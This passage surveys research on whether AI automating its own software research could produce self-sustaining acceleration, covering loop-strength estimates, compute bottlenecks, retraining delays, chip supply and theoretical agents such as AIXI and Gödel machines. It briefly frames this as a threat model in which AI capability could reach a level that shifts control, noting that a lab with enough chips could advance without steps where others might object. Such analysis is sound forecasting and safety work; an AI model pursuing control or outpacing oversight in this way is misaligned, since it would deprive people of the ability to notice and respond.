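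Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, are one ECI point apart. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would therefore meet the threshold if it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

They then roughly compared this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the feedback loop had a bit more than half the strength needed for progress to keep accelerating. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would have raised research effort by less than 50%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

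Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But they argue that the gain per point has already risen, and they expect it to keep rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since those two early models were of little use for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests its researchers were finding AI much more useful.

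An average over 16 points could hide such a rise. If the first eight points had made engineers only 20% more productive and the next eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points would have raised productivity by about 15%, which is almost exactly the threshold. Nobody has published figures that would show whether the gain was distributed this way.

### Why other estimates are so much lower

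The futurist Ramez Naam later reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong and that the question needs better data.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the same model, so the difference comes from the inputs. If the threshold is 1, Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation gives a strength of 0.56, while Naam's range corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2. To give Naam's range with the other two elasticities unchanged, research effort would need to have risen only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, instead of fourfold.

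There is good reason to think the increase was that small. The fourfold figure refers to engineers' productivity, but research also needs chips for experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of those. Cunningham and colleagues mention this but leave it out of their 9%. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If people account for a third of research inputs, making them four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold.

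The table shows the effect of this adjustment and two others. One replaces the fourfold gain with a twofold gain, the top of the range from a METR survey of technical workers. The other raises r from 1 to 2.1, its value if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Share of research inputs it applies to | r | Strength of the loop (threshold = 1) |
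|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | All | 1 | 0.56 |
| Twofold | All | 1 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold | One third | 1 | 0.19 |
| Twofold | One third | 1 | 0.09 |
| Fourfold | All | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| Fourfold | One third | 2.1 | 0.39 |

If people count as a third of the inputs, the estimated feedback goes from just under two times too weak to about five times too weak. If we also assume a twofold gain, it is nearly eleven times too weak. So the disagreement is mainly about how much research effort AI has added. The other large uncertainty is the pace of algorithmic progress, which could push the result above the threshold, but only if the engineers' fourfold estimate is right and applies to every part of research.

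The adjusted figures are more believable as an average for the period since early 2025. They are a poor guide to a period in which AI runs the experiments and decides which are worth running, because AI would then save chips as well as labour, and the one-third share would no longer cap its contribution.

Smith summarises Naam's three other reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. The first is a reason to expect a low second elasticity, and the other two are reasons to expect a low r. As of September 2026, Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, but METR has since concluded that Anthropic's progress did speed up in late 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

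### What if returns are logarithmic?

Long before there was any such data, the computer scientist Edward Felten argued that self-improvement might be far too weak to cause an explosion. His Princeton CITP post with the T log T curve used chess as its evidence. Over more than 30 years, exponential gains in computing power and algorithms had raised the best programs' ratings only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in intelligence brings only steady gains in design ability.

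Felten found this very plausible on the basis of complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can do with more resources. The post leaves the question open but argues that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

AI progress on the ECI does look like Felten's chess graph. Each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points. Cunningham and colleagues include these logarithmic returns in their calculation, but the feedback loop can still sustain itself because they assume that each point multiplies research productivity by the same factor. If 15 points make researchers ten times as productive, 30 points make them a hundred times as productive, and this exponential effect offsets the logarithmic returns to computation.

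Felten's conclusion would follow if each point instead added a fixed amount, such as 15% of the original productivity. Then 15 points would make researchers about 3.3 times as productive, and 30 points 5.5 times. Research effort would rise with the logarithm of A, and any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would eventually outweigh this rise.

So straight lines on benchmark graphs are weak evidence either way. We need to know how much an extra point helps research, and the score doesn't measure that. Chess ratings translate directly into odds of winning, but nobody has established how much more a model with a 15-point lead on the ECI contributes to research.

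The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a position similar to Felten's when considering recent systems. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that friction in the process will prevent a fast takeoff. This fits a loop strength below 1, which can still bring a lot of progress, as the ten-doublings example shows.

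### The nuclear reactor comparison

Around the time of his debate with Hanson about whether AI would take off suddenly, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, which was enough for the reaction to double every two minutes. With 0.9994 neutrons, it would have died away. Yudkowsky argued that it makes a similarly huge difference whether an improvement leads to slightly more or slightly less than one further improvement.

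The comparison is correct about the direction of change, but the reactor's speed came from its very short generations. At a growth factor of 1.0006 per generation, doubling takes about 1,150 generations. The reactor's generations averaged roughly a tenth of a second, so doubling took about two minutes. If a generation of AI took six months, doubling at the same rate would take more than 570 years. Ord's point about generation time applies here too. An AI loop would have to be well above the threshold, or have much shorter generations, for crossing it to resemble a chain reaction.

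Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns the analogy into a model. Its "reproduction number" resembles the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each infected person infects:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. σ (sigma) is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. For example, if an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, half of the gain survives, and further progress gets 1% harder, R is 1.5. In the simplest model, all the gain survives, so χ is 1. In that model a is λ and σ is β, so R equals r.

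Burtsev's model includes a delay before an improvement helps to produce the next one. A gain can grow by at most a factor of R during each delay, however much work a laboratory does in the meantime. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, an initial advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double. More money or staff can make AI progress faster without changing R, so rapid progress is not evidence that the loop is above the threshold. Progress may also look ordinary at first when the loop has just crossed the threshold.

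Burtsev simulated several cases, each with a six-month delay. Capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach, with "AGI" set at 0.5 and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) at 0.8.

| Strength of feedback | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| Weak, R always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Moderate, R briefly above 1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 |
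| Very strong | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns of growth and had no measurements to base them on, so the dates are not forecasts. The third row is the most informative. R peaks at only about 1.06, and self-amplification ends when R falls back below 1, before capability reaches 0.5. Yet the time needed to reach 0.8 falls from 96 years to less than 25. An observer would not have seen an obvious takeoff when R passed 1.

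In the model, several companies can also sustain acceleration together when none could do it alone. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, for a combined R of 1.1. Measuring only the effect of a company's own improvements would miss this.

### What a measurement today can and cannot show

Even if someone accurately measured the strength of the loop and found it to be above 1, the acceleration might still end soon, because the strength can change as AI improves. In Felten's logarithmic model, percentage growth rises only until intelligence reaches about 2.7 in the model's units, then falls forever, and long-run growth is barely faster than a straight line. Yet if intelligence starts at 1.5, the growth exponent there is about 2.5, and anyone who assumed it would stay at that value would predict infinite intelligence at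 a finite date.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how a temporary "growth spurt" could happen. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, especially where it can easily check the results. If two kinds of computation each take half of the chips' time and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, just as research can at most double in speed while people still do half of it. Gains are also limited when there is little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at best become twice as fast. Progress might accelerate sharply while these gains lasted, then stall.

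A strength below 1 doesn't rule out later acceleration either. AI could start to do parts of the research that only people can do now, which would raise the effort each improvement adds. A new type of algorithm could open up easier discoveries, which Burtsev represents by moving the limit of the research approach further away. The strength could then rise above 1 again after an earlier burst ended, possibly several times.

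The strength of the feedback loop is also hard to measure from existing data, even at a single moment. Estimates of r divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, which is valid only while efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. If AI begins to speed up research substantially, that growth will no longer be steady, and the estimate will become unreliable when it is most needed. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts still disagree mainly because strong evidence is lacking. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) identifies the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and concludes that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

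Companies could reduce this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. A trial that gave similar teams successive AI models would measure the missing elasticity more directly. Companies would have to repeat it for each new generation, since the result for one model may not hold for the next.

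Watching the pace of progress would take too long to show whether it will keep accelerating. In the ten-doublings example, the third doubling takes 5.2 months if r is 1.2 and 7.4 months if r is 0.8. The estimated doubling time of eight months for language models has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so we could not tell the two cases apart with measurements that imprecise. The fifth doubling takes 4.5 months in the first case and 9.1 in the second, which might be far enough apart to notice, but by the end of that doubling AI would already be 32 times as efficient as at the start.

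## Can a fixed supply of chips and limited time sustain it?

The simplest estimates of r assume that when AI software becomes twice as efficient, a company gets twice as much research done. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas and train the next model, and both take time. A company with a million automated researchers could still progress slowly if it ran short of chips or time.

### When one input runs short

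Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (not the σ in Burtsev's model), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2, a company uses 2% more computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, so hiring more researchers without buying more chips is useless.

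If σ is 1 or more, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, but if σ is below 1, the shortage limits the speed of research, however many researchers are added. The table shows how many times faster research becomes if a company adds researchers but no chips, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
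|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The rows are fairly similar with ten times the researchers, but they differ by a factor of more than 100 with a thousand times as many. Small experiments with extra staff would therefore reveal little about what happens when AI labour becomes abundant.

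Some sceptics take a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, where it describes how easily workers can replace machinery. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with this value, AI progress could become at most about six times as fast as today, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher limit in AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to machinery changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Firms also find ways round a shortage when they have time to reorganise, and AIs doing the research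 might reorganise in days. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software faster.

Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would allow progress at least 32 times as fast as today. It gives a 10–40% chance that AI could make software 100,000 times as efficient in less than a year without new hardware. These figures rest mostly on judgement about what a very large number of researchers could do, since nobody has measured σ over such a wide range. But the objections to using the manufacturing figure are sound, particularly the objection to extrapolating from a twofold change to a thousandfold one.

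### Running the AI researchers

Tadepalli models the chips that run the AI researchers themselves. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as higher efficiency.

A company needs both chips and time. If its chips can run AI researchers equal to ten times its human staff, its research capacity can be at most 11 times that of the human staff alone. Teaching AI to do more kinds of task can't raise this limit, because the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks.

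If AI work is practically free but people still have to do half of the tasks, Tadepalli's assumed σ of 0.61 between tasks limits research capacity to about six times that of the human staff. If people had to do only 10%, the limit would be about 370 times. That is much higher than the tenfold limit in the earlier 90% example because here plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work.

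In the long run, whichever of the two improves more slowly determines the overall pace, so Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each. Acceleration sustains itself only if both values are above 1.

Four pooled estimates suggest that the computation AI needs for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so this efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort.

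Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI completes half of the time. That horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for roughly 46% of the growth. Judging by task lengths in METR's test set, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

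Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The pace of efficiency progress matters more than everything else combined. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

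The capability figure may be too high. It comes from only 96 tasks, and much of what researchers do, such as deciding which problem to work on, is hard to turn into a timed test.

Tadepalli leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is. Two other simplifications make it look less likely. The first is that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small. If AI could do everything, only the efficiency condition would remain, and that holds in 56% of the simulations. The second is that superhuman judgement about research is treated as cheaper human judgement, when it might lead to discoveries that people would never make.

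### Testing ideas

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the other 90% for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Companies evidently find experiments worth paying for at today's prices, but we can't infer from this whether a company with far more researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

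In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the past choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). They collected 27 observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes.

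On this approach σ is 2.58. Computing power can then replace researchers easily, and researchers can replace computing power.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a model based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, each near-full-size experiment costs ten times more. The price of these experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, but companies did not replace experiments with researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

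The two approaches have very different consequences:

1. If σ is above 1, chips are no obstacle in the long run, and acceleration sustains itself whenever r is above 1.
2. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight, which cuts the returns to AI labour about threefold, to below 1.
3. If σ is below 1, acceleration can't continue indefinitely unless ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

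Their data are too weak to choose between the approaches. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's compute suggests a very different ratio, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both, especially the second. The first result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

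The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. But if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the company's best, and the company uses each gain in efficiency to make its best model more capable, the number of useful experiments doesn't grow.

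Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-full-size experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, because if researchers and experiments were perfect complements, extra researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence that companies could manage with a fixed stock of chips, since they had more chips every year for smaller experiments.

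### Training the successors

Small experiments can mislead if an idea works only in large models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain and found that the most important ideas worked only in large models.

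The researchers trained small models with newer components removed one at a time and measured how much more computation each model needed to reach the same accuracy. They also compared transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type. Together, the changes they tested made the small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76 times.

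Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformers' advantage grew as the models got better, from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers made training about 350 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The switch to transformers and the better balance, which both help more at large scale, account for 88% of those doublings.

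The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A small error in the estimate of how LSTMs improve with size would change the total considerably. An earlier version of the analysis, which Tadepalli quotes, gave a total of 6,930. But the direct measurements alone show that an algorithm's value can depend on how much computing power its users have.

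This matters for r because past estimates of algorithmic progress come from a period when companies were training larger models every year. Part of the measured progress came from old ideas that became more valuable as the models grew, and that part would end if the stock of chips stopped growing. The improvements that don't depend on scale made training only about 2.6 times as efficient in 11 years, or about 9% a year. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, r would be about 0.1.

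The 9% figure is too pessimistic for a company that already has a huge stock of chips. If someone invented an architecture as good as the transformer tomorrow, the company would get the full benefit at its present scale without buying anything, and the figure leaves out every discovery of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at 2023 and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, the move to reasoning models alone improved performance about as much as ten times the training compute would.

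Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress and make big ideas harder to recognise, because those ideas look modest in small trials. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model's capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Once efficiency exceeds training compute, better algorithms don't increase capability until the company gets more chips.

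They also give the best reply, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were planning for it. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of them, as university laboratories already do with their small budgets. There is little evidence about how much such a search would find, because no leading company has yet had to rely on one.

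### Waiting for the next model

Even with plenty of chips, a better training method has no benefit until someone trains a model with it. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If training always took that long, each new generation of AI would take at least three months, however quickly researchers found better algorithms.

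Forethought argues that training times would shrink. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Suppose that without retraining, the pace of progress would double after every five doublings of efficiency, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1.2. To halve the whole cycle, the company must also use a sixth doubling to halve its training time. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer, and p falls to about 1.17, still above 1.

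The delay is much longer if training still takes months when AI suddenly becomes able to do all the research. Forethought also simulated this case, with software progress initially about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity, so the differences between columns are more meaningful than the individual numbers.

| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
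|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, which could matter a great deal to anyone trying to respond, but it doesn't stop the acceleration.

The argument depends on dividing training among chips well enough that every efficiency gain shortens the run. Some training steps have to follow others, so there must be a minimum time, though nobody knows what it is. When a company reaches that minimum, the generations stop getting shorter, though growth can still be very fast, as in the earlier example with a three-month minimum. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses the same problem in research. If a project needs twelve week-long experiments in sequence, it takes twelve weeks whether it has ten researchers or ten million.

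Some improvements require no retraining. Developers can give a model better instructions or tools, or store its parameters less precisely so that it runs on fewer chips, and see the benefit almost immediately. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, takes longer, but still far less time than training a new model from scratch. These faster improvements could sustain progress between full training runs until their gains ran out.

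Feedback loops that involve hardware are slower. A loop that requires a new data centre or chip factory takes years, and one that requires better chip-making machines, Ord's example, may take decades. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback outside software may take five to 20 years to transform society, while a software explosion might take a few months.

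### Buying more chips

Real companies don't have a fixed stock of chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Revenue from better AI could also buy more chips, which would help produce still better AI. Chips would then be part of the feedback loop, and progress could keep accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do it alone.

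In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the different loops add up to more than 1. Their rough estimate for the software loop was 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.44. If the software loop's strength is instead 0.19, as in the earlier calculation that counted people as a third of research inputs, the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.81. Cunningham and colleagues have very little evidence for how strong the economic loops are. Leading companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still provide much of the money these companies spend, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as sales.

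*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the economic loop with feedback between different fields of research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The infinite growth is an artifact of the model, but the low figure of 5% suggests that AI wouldn't have to be good at every kind of research for progress in other fields to start strengthening the software loop.

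Capital is one limit on growth in the stock of chips. If spending on AI chips started at 0.5% of the world's economic output and tripled every year, it would exceed today's entire output in less than five years, so its growth would have to slow long before then. Cheaper chips would postpone the problem. Much faster economic growth would too, but in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

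Electricity and local opposition are more immediate limits. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance, and over three years they cancelled projects worth $85 billion. These obstacles would directly slow the economic loop but would have little effect on a software loop running on chips a company had already installed.

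### How large a stock is enough?

The threshold argument requires only enough chips to reach the level of AI that would shift control. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI software 100 times as efficient would be enough. The table shows the shortest time this could take with a fixed stock of chips, if a shortage of computing power limits how much AI can speed up research. It assumes that people alone would need six months to double the efficiency for the first time, and that the company has unlimited AI researchers from the first day. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

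| Maximum speed-up | Time if β is 0.5 | Time if β is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None (people alone) | 11 years | 22 years |
| 2 times (σ = 0.5) | 5 years | 11 years |
| 5.7 times (σ = 0.71) | 23 months | 4 years |
| 32 times (σ = 0.83) | 4 months | 8 months |

None of these cases involves self-sustaining acceleration. Research reaches its maximum speed on the first day, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. In the bottom row, AI would still become 100 times as efficient within four months. That is barely longer than one training run today, so retraining time would probably be the tighter limit. In the second row, governments and rival companies would have at least five years to react.

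The last two rows differ in σ, which is 0.71 in one and 0.83 in the other. Whitfill and Wu's estimates run from about zero to more than 2.5, so we can't tell from present data which row is closer to the truth, or whether there is a maximum at all.

If the leading company needed more chips, getting them would be hard to hide. At the recent growth rate, a tenfold increase takes about two years, and the company would have to raise money, find electricity and persuade local authorities to let it build. Other people could notice and object at each step, whereas a company that already had enough chips could go ahead without taking those steps.

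## Does the system have to be competent in every domain?

A system could be far better than people at improving AI and still be hopeless at negotiating a contract or running a hospital. Such a system would score low under the best-known mathematical theories of machine intelligence, because they measure intelligence by performance across an endless range of tasks.

### Intelligence across every possible environment

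Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. They made "wide range" exact by including every environment that a computer program could describe. An agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

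The sum runs over all these environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in one of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

On this measure, superhuman skill at a single complicated task adds almost nothing to a system's score. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 1 divided by a 302-digit number. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. That is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence, because if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still play well, while Deep Blue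 would be useless until people reprogrammed it. But the score is a poor guide to danger, since a system that could break into any computer and do nothing else would also score close to zero.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with the highest possible score, works like this:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones more weight.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
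3. It works out what might follow from each possible action, under every remaining hypothesis, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments and give simpler ones more weight. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter give an example of how a sensible choice can go wrong. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the 13th note, an intelligent player has learned to always say yes, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the 13th. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

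An agent that already knows a lot about its surroundings can also beat AIXI there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving software at anything unrelated to driving.

### The price of being optimal everywhere

AIXI can't run on any computer, because no program can work out K for every environment. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) describes a computable version that outperforms any agent limited to time t and size l. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, this version needs more than 10³⁰⁰ times as long as the agents it outperforms.

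Even AIXI's optimality is weaker than it seems, because the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of reference computer (roughly, the programming language). Legg and Hutter expected this choice to make little difference to highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference computer was simple. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed starting weights that make AIXI almost certain that departing from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings even a modest reward, AIXI never departs from it, so it never finds out that the punishment isn't real.

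Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of weights over environments make AIXI follow a fixed routine, which can be any computable one, however stupid. If we then score AIXI with ordinary weights, it can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence. AIXI has also been called Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. They proved that every agent, even one that always does the same thing, has this property when the class contains all computable environments. The weights Leike and Hutter used are contrived, so AIXI might do well with natural ones, but nobody has found a principled way to say which weights are natural.

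We can't infer what a finite system can do from AIXI's optimality or its uncomputability. A struggle for control would happen in one environment, with particular people, computers and laws, so an agent's average performance across all other environments would hardly matter. Uncomputability rules out a machine that is optimal everywhere, but a machine can beat people at a given task without being optimal at anything. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about complexity theory: its limits on problem-solving often concern the worst case, and approximate solutions can work well in practice. Finding the shortest route through thousands of towns may be intractable in general, but delivery companies manage with routes that are nearly as short.

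Today's systems might still be linked to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text resembles AIXI's method of prediction with limited resources, and that it might get closer to the ideal with scale. They say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive. Even if they are right, we would know which direction systems are moving in, but not how far they would have to go before control could shift.

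### A machine that must prove its improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Part of it works on a task while another part searches for proofs. Its designers give it axioms describing its hardware, its own code and what they know of its environment, along with a formula that defines success. The machine switches to new code when it finds a proof that switching now has a higher expected value than carrying on as before. The new code may replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher.

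Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is "globally optimal". If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes every better change it might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that it is better than waiting. The machine doesn't have to work everything out first. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that it should leave for the supermarket now and plan the route in detail later.

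The theorem takes the axioms and the formula for success as given, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful change. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. So even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine has to ignore some changes that would help. With limited power, it also has to ignore changes it can't prove useful in time. Most AI research would fall into this category, because researchers can rarely prove in advance that a new training method will produce a better model and have to test it instead.

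Engineers who borrowed the idea dropped the requirement for proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review several successors that keep a change if it does well on a benchmark or a statistical estimate. These systems can therefore use improvements that nobody can prove, but they can also keep changes that aren't improvements, and most level off quickly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sustained self-improvement may require a system to have, and use, an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that current language models have one. That might matter for a program rewriting itself in isolation, but it is less clear why it would hold back AI systems working as researchers at a company, which could open the files that make up the next model and test it as people do.

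A Gödel machine doesn't need broad skills either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine only has to find a short route through a network within a time limit. It could rewrite itself to do this better and never learn anything else. Schmidhuber also answers an objection based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can settle interesting questions about what every possible program does. He replies that a machine with a limited lifetime will encounter only a limited number of events, so the theorem's infinite range of cases is irrelevant to it.

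### The loop needs only some skills

Cunningham and colleagues model this kind of lopsided progress by dividing AI capability into a narrow kind, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on narrow capability. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI made little difference to farms, courts or hospitals.

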